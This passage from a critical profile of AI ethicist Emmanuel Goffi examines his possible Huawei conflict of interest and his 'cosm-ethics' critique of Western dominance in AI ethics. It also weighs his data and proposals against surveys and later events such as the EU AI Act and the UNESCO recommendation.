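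There is no known report of a winner or a finished white paper, and the prize is the institute's latest project with a firm date. Both directors have continued to use the institute's name when they speak in public. In 2026 it may be active, or it may be mainly a title that two consultants share. On the available evidence, it has been more a platform for its founders' views than a research organisation with staff and a programme, although its website may hold work that has had no outside coverage.

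### Huawei and independence

Global CIO Forum also describes Goffi as "AI Ethics Officer with Huawei", the Chinese telecommunications company. No other profile of him mentions the post. The forum gives no dates or duties, and it isn't clear whether he was an employee or an outside adviser. The same profile calls him co-founder of the Global AI Ethics Institute, so it must date from 2021 or later.

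Readers of Goffi's papers would reasonably want to know about his Huawei role, because he argues that Western countries dominate the ethics of AI, and a large Chinese technology company has an obvious interest in that view. This doesn't make him wrong, and nothing shows that Huawei influenced him. He was already writing about the geopolitics of AI ethics for a French think tank in October 2020, but without a starting date for the Huawei role, it is unclear which came first.

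In a 2025 *American Bazaar* article about a podcast interview with Goffi, Soumoshree Mukherjee reported his advice that company ethics boards should mix insiders with outsiders, because people free of workplace pressure can judge more candidly. By that standard, an ethics officer inside a company needs outsiders to check his work. In the 2024 talk, Goffi said that few people involved in AI seem ready to give up money for principles. He has made no known statement about how either point applied to him at Huawei.

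In 2013, Goffi asked commanders to have the courage to hear unwelcome truths. An ethics officer depends on the same courage from his company, and a company that lacks it can end his contract.

### Adviser, teacher and columnist

Goffi's next known employer was the Human Technology Foundation, a research network created in 2012. The AI Accelerator Institute listed him as the foundation's head of research for an online discussion on 21 August 2024, while Intelligent Automation Network calls him its head of studies. These are probably two translations of the same French title. He proposed a talk for Intelligent Automation Network's conference about companies that endorse the EU's ethical principles and then struggle to act on them.

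By November 2024 he was teaching at ISEP. GESDA's *Emmanuel R. Goffi* lists him there as professor-researcher in ethics applied to AI and head of the department of ethics, management and students' personal and professional projects. The work resembles his time at Salon, where he also taught ethics to people whose main training was in something else. He is also an associate of Creative Destruction Lab in Paris, in its programme for AI start-ups.

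He also advises companies, calling himself an "ethics sherpa" who guides them in building ethics into their digital work. GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy, lists his research associations in Morocco, Brazil, Canada and Iran. The Moroccan one is with a team at Université Mohammed Premier in Oujda, and the Brazilian one with a centre at the University of São Paulo. He co-founded two professional groups, the Collectif des éthiciens du numérique and Digital Ethicists. In the 2025 interview, he pointed out that AI ethicists have no standard certification and that organisations find it hard to tell who is qualified.

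He was still concerned with weapons, and said in the same interview that responsibility for what a military autonomous system does often depends on an investigation after the event, which may extend to the operator's superiors and legal advisers. This approach would not satisfy Robert Sparrow, but it is more practical than Goffi's 2012 warning because armed forces already hold such inquiries when people make mistakes.

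Since then his most regular public work has been a philosophy column, "La Philo Tech", on the French podcast Trench Tech. He was still one of the podcast's columnists on 28 November 2025, when the team recorded the episode *IA et travail*. In one instalment, *Cette confusion conceptuelle qui met l'humanité en danger*, he criticises the habit of treating ethics and *déontologie* as the same thing in discussions of AI. *Déontologie* usually means a profession's code of conduct, a sense that goes back to Jeremy Bentham, and Goffi contrasts Bentham's rules from above with Kant's morality from below. He had made much the same complaint about the army's code in 2013.

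## The case against Western dominance in AI ethics, 2019 to 2026

Since leaving the Air Force, Goffi has mainly argued that a few Western governments and companies write the ethics of AI for everyone else. He opposes universalism, the view that some moral values apply to people of every culture. He prefers cultural pluralism, in which rules for AI draw on many ethical traditions and may differ between societies. He made this argument most fully in a July 2021 paper in the *AI Ethics Journal* and has changed it little since.

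### From cosmetics to cosm-ethics

The paper's key word had appeared two years earlier, in 2019, when Goffi wrote two articles for the Institut Sapiens titled "De l'éthique à la cosm-éthique". The first covers what ethics is not, and the second what it is. They partly fill the gap before 2020 in the University of Manitoba's list of his work.

"Cosm-éthique" combines "cosmetics" and "ethics", and means using the vocabulary of ethics without doing ethics. In the 2021 paper, Goffi compared it to make-up that hides the pursuit of strategic interests. For example, a company might advertise "responsible AI" without ever asking whether it should build the product.

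Goffi explains cosm-ethics through international relations. States compete for power through AI, and the United States and China lead. A state that can't match them technically can still gain power by writing the norms, since whoever sets the standard shapes the market. Companies go along with this because ethical codes help them avoid binding law. They and their governments favour the undemanding deontology he had criticised in the army, because it requires only compliance.

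The European Union is his main example. In April 2019 the European Commission's expert group presented "trustworthy AI" as a service to humanity and the common good. Goffi pointed to another sentence in the group's guidelines, which calls trustworthiness "a prerequisite for people and societies to develop, deploy and use AI systems". In its 2018 strategy, the EU had openly said it wanted European businesses to adopt AI in the face of fierce competition. Goffi did not object to that aim, but he objected to the EU presenting trustworthiness as a duty when it wanted it as a means to competitiveness. He quoted Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher from the expert group, who had called the trustworthy AI story "a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers".

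These documents show that the EU had commercial motives, but not that its ethics was fake. A carmaker may fit better brakes because safe cars sell, but the brakes still work. In 2021 Goffi didn't have the evidence he needed, which was a case where the EU chose sales over ethics when the two conflicted.

### Counting the codes

The charge of dominance rests on a count of documents. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of ethical principles or guidelines for AI. Goffi wrote that 57 came from Western countries, which have about 15% of the world's population. The researchers did not use "the West" as a category, but their published figures add up to his number: 21 documents from the United States, 13 from the United Kingdom, 19 from the EU and its member states, and one each from Canada, Australia, Norway and Iceland. (An earlier version of the study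 gives 20 and 14 for the first two, with the same total.)

That is 68%. Only eight documents came from other countries, four of them from Japan, and the remaining 19 came from international bodies or had no clear origin. Goffi could have cited a higher figure, because the Western share was 88% among documents with a national or EU origin.

He also wrongly credited the same study with finding 1,080 "documents pertaining to ethical principles". The study covered 84 documents. Its team attached 3,457 labels, which researchers call "codes", to passages in those documents, and 1,180 of the labels concerned ethical principles. In a January 2021 article, which Beyond the Horizon republished in English, Goffi copied the number correctly but apparently took the labels for codes of ethics. By July he was calling them documents and giving the number as 1,080. The mistake matters because he went on to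 argue that the number of texts made a coherent set of norms impossible. The other inventories he cited in January listed 126 and 166 texts, which is still a lot.

He also overlooked how the researchers had searched. They accepted documents only in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, and stopped looking in April 2019. The sample included no Chinese documents. RealKM (2019) noted that the Beijing AI Principles, which leading Chinese institutes and companies had endorsed, came out too late to be included. Of the 84 documents, 24 addressed only the issuer's own staff or members. Goffi counts a Finnish company's code for its employees towards Western dominance, although it imposes nothing on anyone in Kenya.

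A larger count gave almost the same result. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, analysed 200 documents from 37 countries. The United States and Canada produced 69 and Western Europe 63, together 66%. China had 11, Japan eight and Latin America seven, while India and the whole of Africa had one each. The team read five languages, again none of them Asian, and suspected that its method missed relevant material. It pointed out that 17 of the 55 African Union states had data protection laws, which a search for AI guidelines doesn't pick up.

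Since then, governments elsewhere have written much more. Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) still found most initiatives in rich countries, particularly in the United States and Europe, but activity was growing in Latin America, South Asia and, more recently, Africa. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) report in *Global Index on Responsible AI* that 126 of 135 governments now show some commitment to responsible AI. The gap between the Global North and South is widest in binding law. Where a framework covered one of the policy areas they reviewed, it was binding in 58% of cases in the North and 22% in the South. The EU's AI Act accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections gained since the index's first edition.

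Treaty-making is lopsided too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examines the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention. Five were Latin American and the rest were rich countries. None were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Goffi's complaint about who writes the rules is therefore stronger today for law than for the voluntary guidelines he counted.

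### Privacy for one person or for a village

Goffi thinks AI ethicists rely too heavily on virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism, the three main Western theories. He suggested adding Buddhism, Shinto, Islam and Ubuntu, a southern African ethic in which people are who they are through their relations with others. He discussed each in only a sentence or two.

He also wrongly gave the Treaty of Waitangi as an example of progress that followed a 2019 conference in Sydney on culture and AI. The British Crown and Māori chiefs signed that treaty in 1840. He probably meant the Māori guidelines for AI that Karaitiana Taiuru published in May 2020, which have the treaty's name in their title, since he had cited them correctly in January.

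He did make one concrete claim about Ubuntu, that it treats privacy as collective. This could make a difference if, for example, a company wanted to train a system on clinic records from a rural district to predict which HIV patients will stop treatment. Corrêa and colleagues describe the usual idea of privacy as an individual's right to choose how far to expose himself to the world. A designer working from that idea would ask each patient for consent, collect as little data as possible, remove the names and let people withdraw. The designer would consider the patients' privacy protected if nobody could trace a record to any of them.

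A designer who started from Ubuntu would see that, even with names removed, the results might mark the whole district as high-risk. Lenders or employers could then turn away anyone who lived there, including people who had refused to take part. So this designer would meet the community before collecting any data, give it a say over publishing district-level results, and agree with it on what it would get in return. In *Multicultural Design and Ubuntu Ethics*, Townsend and Shozi argue more generally that a system has to follow the rules of the culture it enters.

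The collective view also has a weakness. A designer who consulted only the elders would fail a woman who hides her HIV status from her family, because she needs protection from her community. A sensible design would require consent from both the individual and the community. The community safeguard comes from Ubuntu, but it could also help people in a poor suburb of Paris, because lenders can write off their neighbourhood in the same way. This supports Goffi's claim that designers can learn from other traditions, but it doesn't support separate rules for separate regions.

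Non-Western governments also differ on privacy. Corrêa and colleagues contrast a 2018 Chinese white paper, which accepted that AI could gather more data than people had agreed to give, with an Indian government discussion paper, which called for the public to understand AI well enough to give real consent. India's position was closer to the European Union's than to China's.

### Regional clusters and a mediator

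In 2021 Goffi wanted each region to set its own limits on AI from the bottom up, with a neutral body to mediate between them. He and his co-director at the Global AI Ethics Institute returned to the plan in *Respecting cultural diversity in ethics applied to AI* (Goffi and Momcilovic, 2022), where they proposed "regulatory clusters", groups of willing countries whose rules would reflect their shared beliefs and interests. They gave the EU's own regulation as an example, so they accept European rules within Europe but object to exporting them.

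They modelled the mediator on the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system. When they wrote, that system had been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States was blocking the appointment of judges. The design is also a problem, because WTO panels settle disputes by applying trade rules that the members have already agreed on. If the clusters had agreed on nothing, a mediator would have no rules to apply and could only encourage them to bargain.

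The paper also makes a new legal argument, citing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the 1966 covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, and UNESCO's 2001 declaration on cultural diversity. It then ties culture to human security, the theme of the seminar Goffi helped organise at Salon in 2010. On this reasoning, imposing foreign norms on people threatens their security, because security depends on dignity and dignity depends on culture.

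Parts of the paper conflict with the pluralism it defends. Goffi and Momcilovic wrote that ethical debate is "a Western luxury" that some communities can't afford, and that ordinary people in Confucian or Muslim cultures do not question the decisions of legitimate authorities. Few Western codes generalise so broadly. The claim about authorities also undermines the 2021 proposal that the grassroots should decide, because it implies that much of humanity would leave the decision to its rulers. Goffi himself had complained in his January 2021 article that preconceptions about Islam kept Muslims out of the debate.

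In 2023 Goffi extended the argument to education in a chapter on what African "AI ethics" should be taught in Africa. He had previously argued, in an article for aivancity, that people present ethics as a cure for everything and that schools should teach it as rigorously as any other subject. Teaching may be the most practical way to apply his pluralism, because a lecturer in Accra can teach Ubuntu alongside Kant without waiting for a treaty.

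### Objections

Goffi wrote in 2021 that universal values do not exist, citing Jobin and colleagues' finding that no single principle appeared in all 84 documents they reviewed. But transparency appeared in 73 of them, and omitting a principle is different from rejecting it. He also argued that if people shared their values, nobody would have to struggle for global regulation, but people everywhere condemn theft and still need laws against it.

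Goffi's reliance on declarations that claim to speak for all humanity is harder to explain, because he denies that universal values exist. His best defence is that Western governments signed these texts, so he can hold them to their commitments without believing in universal values himself. That defence fails when he and Momčilović call respect for cultural differences "nonnegotiable", because a value that binds everyone whether or not they agree is universal. Goffi cites Article 4 of the UNESCO declaration because it makes the defence of diversity an ethical imperative, but he doesn't mention that it also forbids anyone to use cultural diversity as a reason to infringe human rights. His sources best support a common ethical minimum with room for variation above it. He may be close to that view, since he rejects both relativism and absolutism, but he has never specified what the minimum would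 be.

Goffi also reused his Kantian argument about soldiers and their code to conclude that applying ethical standards doesn't make an AI system acceptable. The argument has the same weakness here, since a patient cares whether the system works, not why its makers followed the rules. If a company tests its diagnostic software on dark skin only because a code requires it, dark-skinned patients are still safer. Goffi could reply that people who merely comply will do the minimum and miss problems the code doesn't cover, which is a good reason to want more than codes but doesn't make codes useless.

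He had better evidence in Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which he quoted on whether guidelines affect decisions in AI: "No, most often not." But this undercuts his main charge, because if codes hardly change what anyone does, the West can't be ruling the world through them. Perhaps codes have power because they determine which questions people discuss, even when nobody obeys them. Goffi and Momcilovic suggested something like this in 2022, but that power is much weaker than the "tyranny" they describe.

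Other scholars doubt that cultures disagree as deeply as Goffi thinks. In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues argued that misunderstanding and mistrust do more damage than real conflicts of values, and that people can often agree on a practical measure without agreeing on the principle behind it. The surveys partly support this view. Five principles, including privacy and responsibility, each appear in more than half of the 84 documents, and RealKM judged the Beijing principles consistent with the survey's full list of eleven.

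Goffi answers that people agree on the words but mean different things by them. Jobin and colleagues did find large differences in how documents interpret each principle, but most of those documents were Western. The differences are largely between Western companies, regulators and campaign groups, so they show little about how cultures differ. The Chinese and Indian papers on privacy are better evidence for Goffi, although two are too few to settle the question.

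One contrast that Goffi and Momcilovic drew looks doubtful. They traced the wish to keep AI under human control to Aristotle's ladder of nature, which places humans at the top, and contrasted it with traditions such as Confucianism. But China's own guidelines also stress that AI should be controllable, according to *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025).

### Forecasts and later statements

In 2021 Goffi predicted that China and other rising powers would refuse to yield to Western ethical rules. He also expected the EU's proliferation of norms to end in deregulation, as companies ignored the rules, exploited grey areas or moved elsewhere.

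Four months later, all 193 member states of UNESCO, including China, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The United States was not a member at the time. The adoption showed that states could agree on a universal text. Goffi could fairly reply that the recommendation is not binding and that governments that closely monitor their citizens adopted it anyway, which is what he means by cosm-ethics.

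Chinese academics do not seem hostile to European rules either. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, a survey of Chinese scholarship, found 110 papers that referred to ethical guidelines. Of these, 40 mentioned the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI and 28 mentioned guidelines from the Chinese government. These figures don't suggest a culture that rejects foreign norms, though academics can cite a text without endorsing it and don't make Chinese policy.

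The EU added binding rules to its ethical language when the AI Act became law in August 2024. The Act's bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models that August. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed postponing most of the duties for high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026, as part of a package meant to simplify the rules and help European companies compete. This is close to the example Goffi lacked in 2021, because the Commission was willing to delay protections when they conflicted with competitiveness. It did not propose abandoning those protections, and the bans remained in force.

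He was less accurate about where resistance would come from. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the joint declaration on inclusive AI, while the United States and Britain refused. That July, the heads of large European companies asked the EU to pause the AI Act. The dispute over AI rules has so far divided the West at least as much as it has set the West against China.

*Understanding AI and power* supports Goffi's wider complaint. It argues that the spread of EU rules strengthens rights but also turns a distinctly European idea of ethics into a global one. His regional approach has also made some progress. Digital Regulation Platform's *A guide towards collaborative AI frameworks* describes regional frameworks in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia, though nobody has set up the mediator. In a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues, Vilas Dhar of the Patrick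 J. McGovern Foundation argues that countries in the Global South lack bargaining power because they depend on technology they can't yet replace. If he is right, letting each region write its own rules will help less than Goffi hopes.

Goffi repeated much of his case in the 2025 podcast interview that Mukherjee reported. He called the AI Act superficial and too rigid for a fast-moving technology, and described dominant powers imposing their values as "cultural tyranny". He also said that what counts as discrimination in one culture may be acceptable in another. This is the hardest part of his pluralism to defend, because the people in that culture who suffer the discrimination may not accept it. No dated statement by him on these questions is known from 2026.

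Goffi is also not known to have said whether AI could cause a catastrophe. In the 2022 paper, he and Momcilovic mention that some people see AI as an existential threat, without saying whether those people are right. They also call full human control of AI an illusion, which would alarm people who fear a catastrophe, but they use the claim only to criticise Western attitudes to nature and technology.
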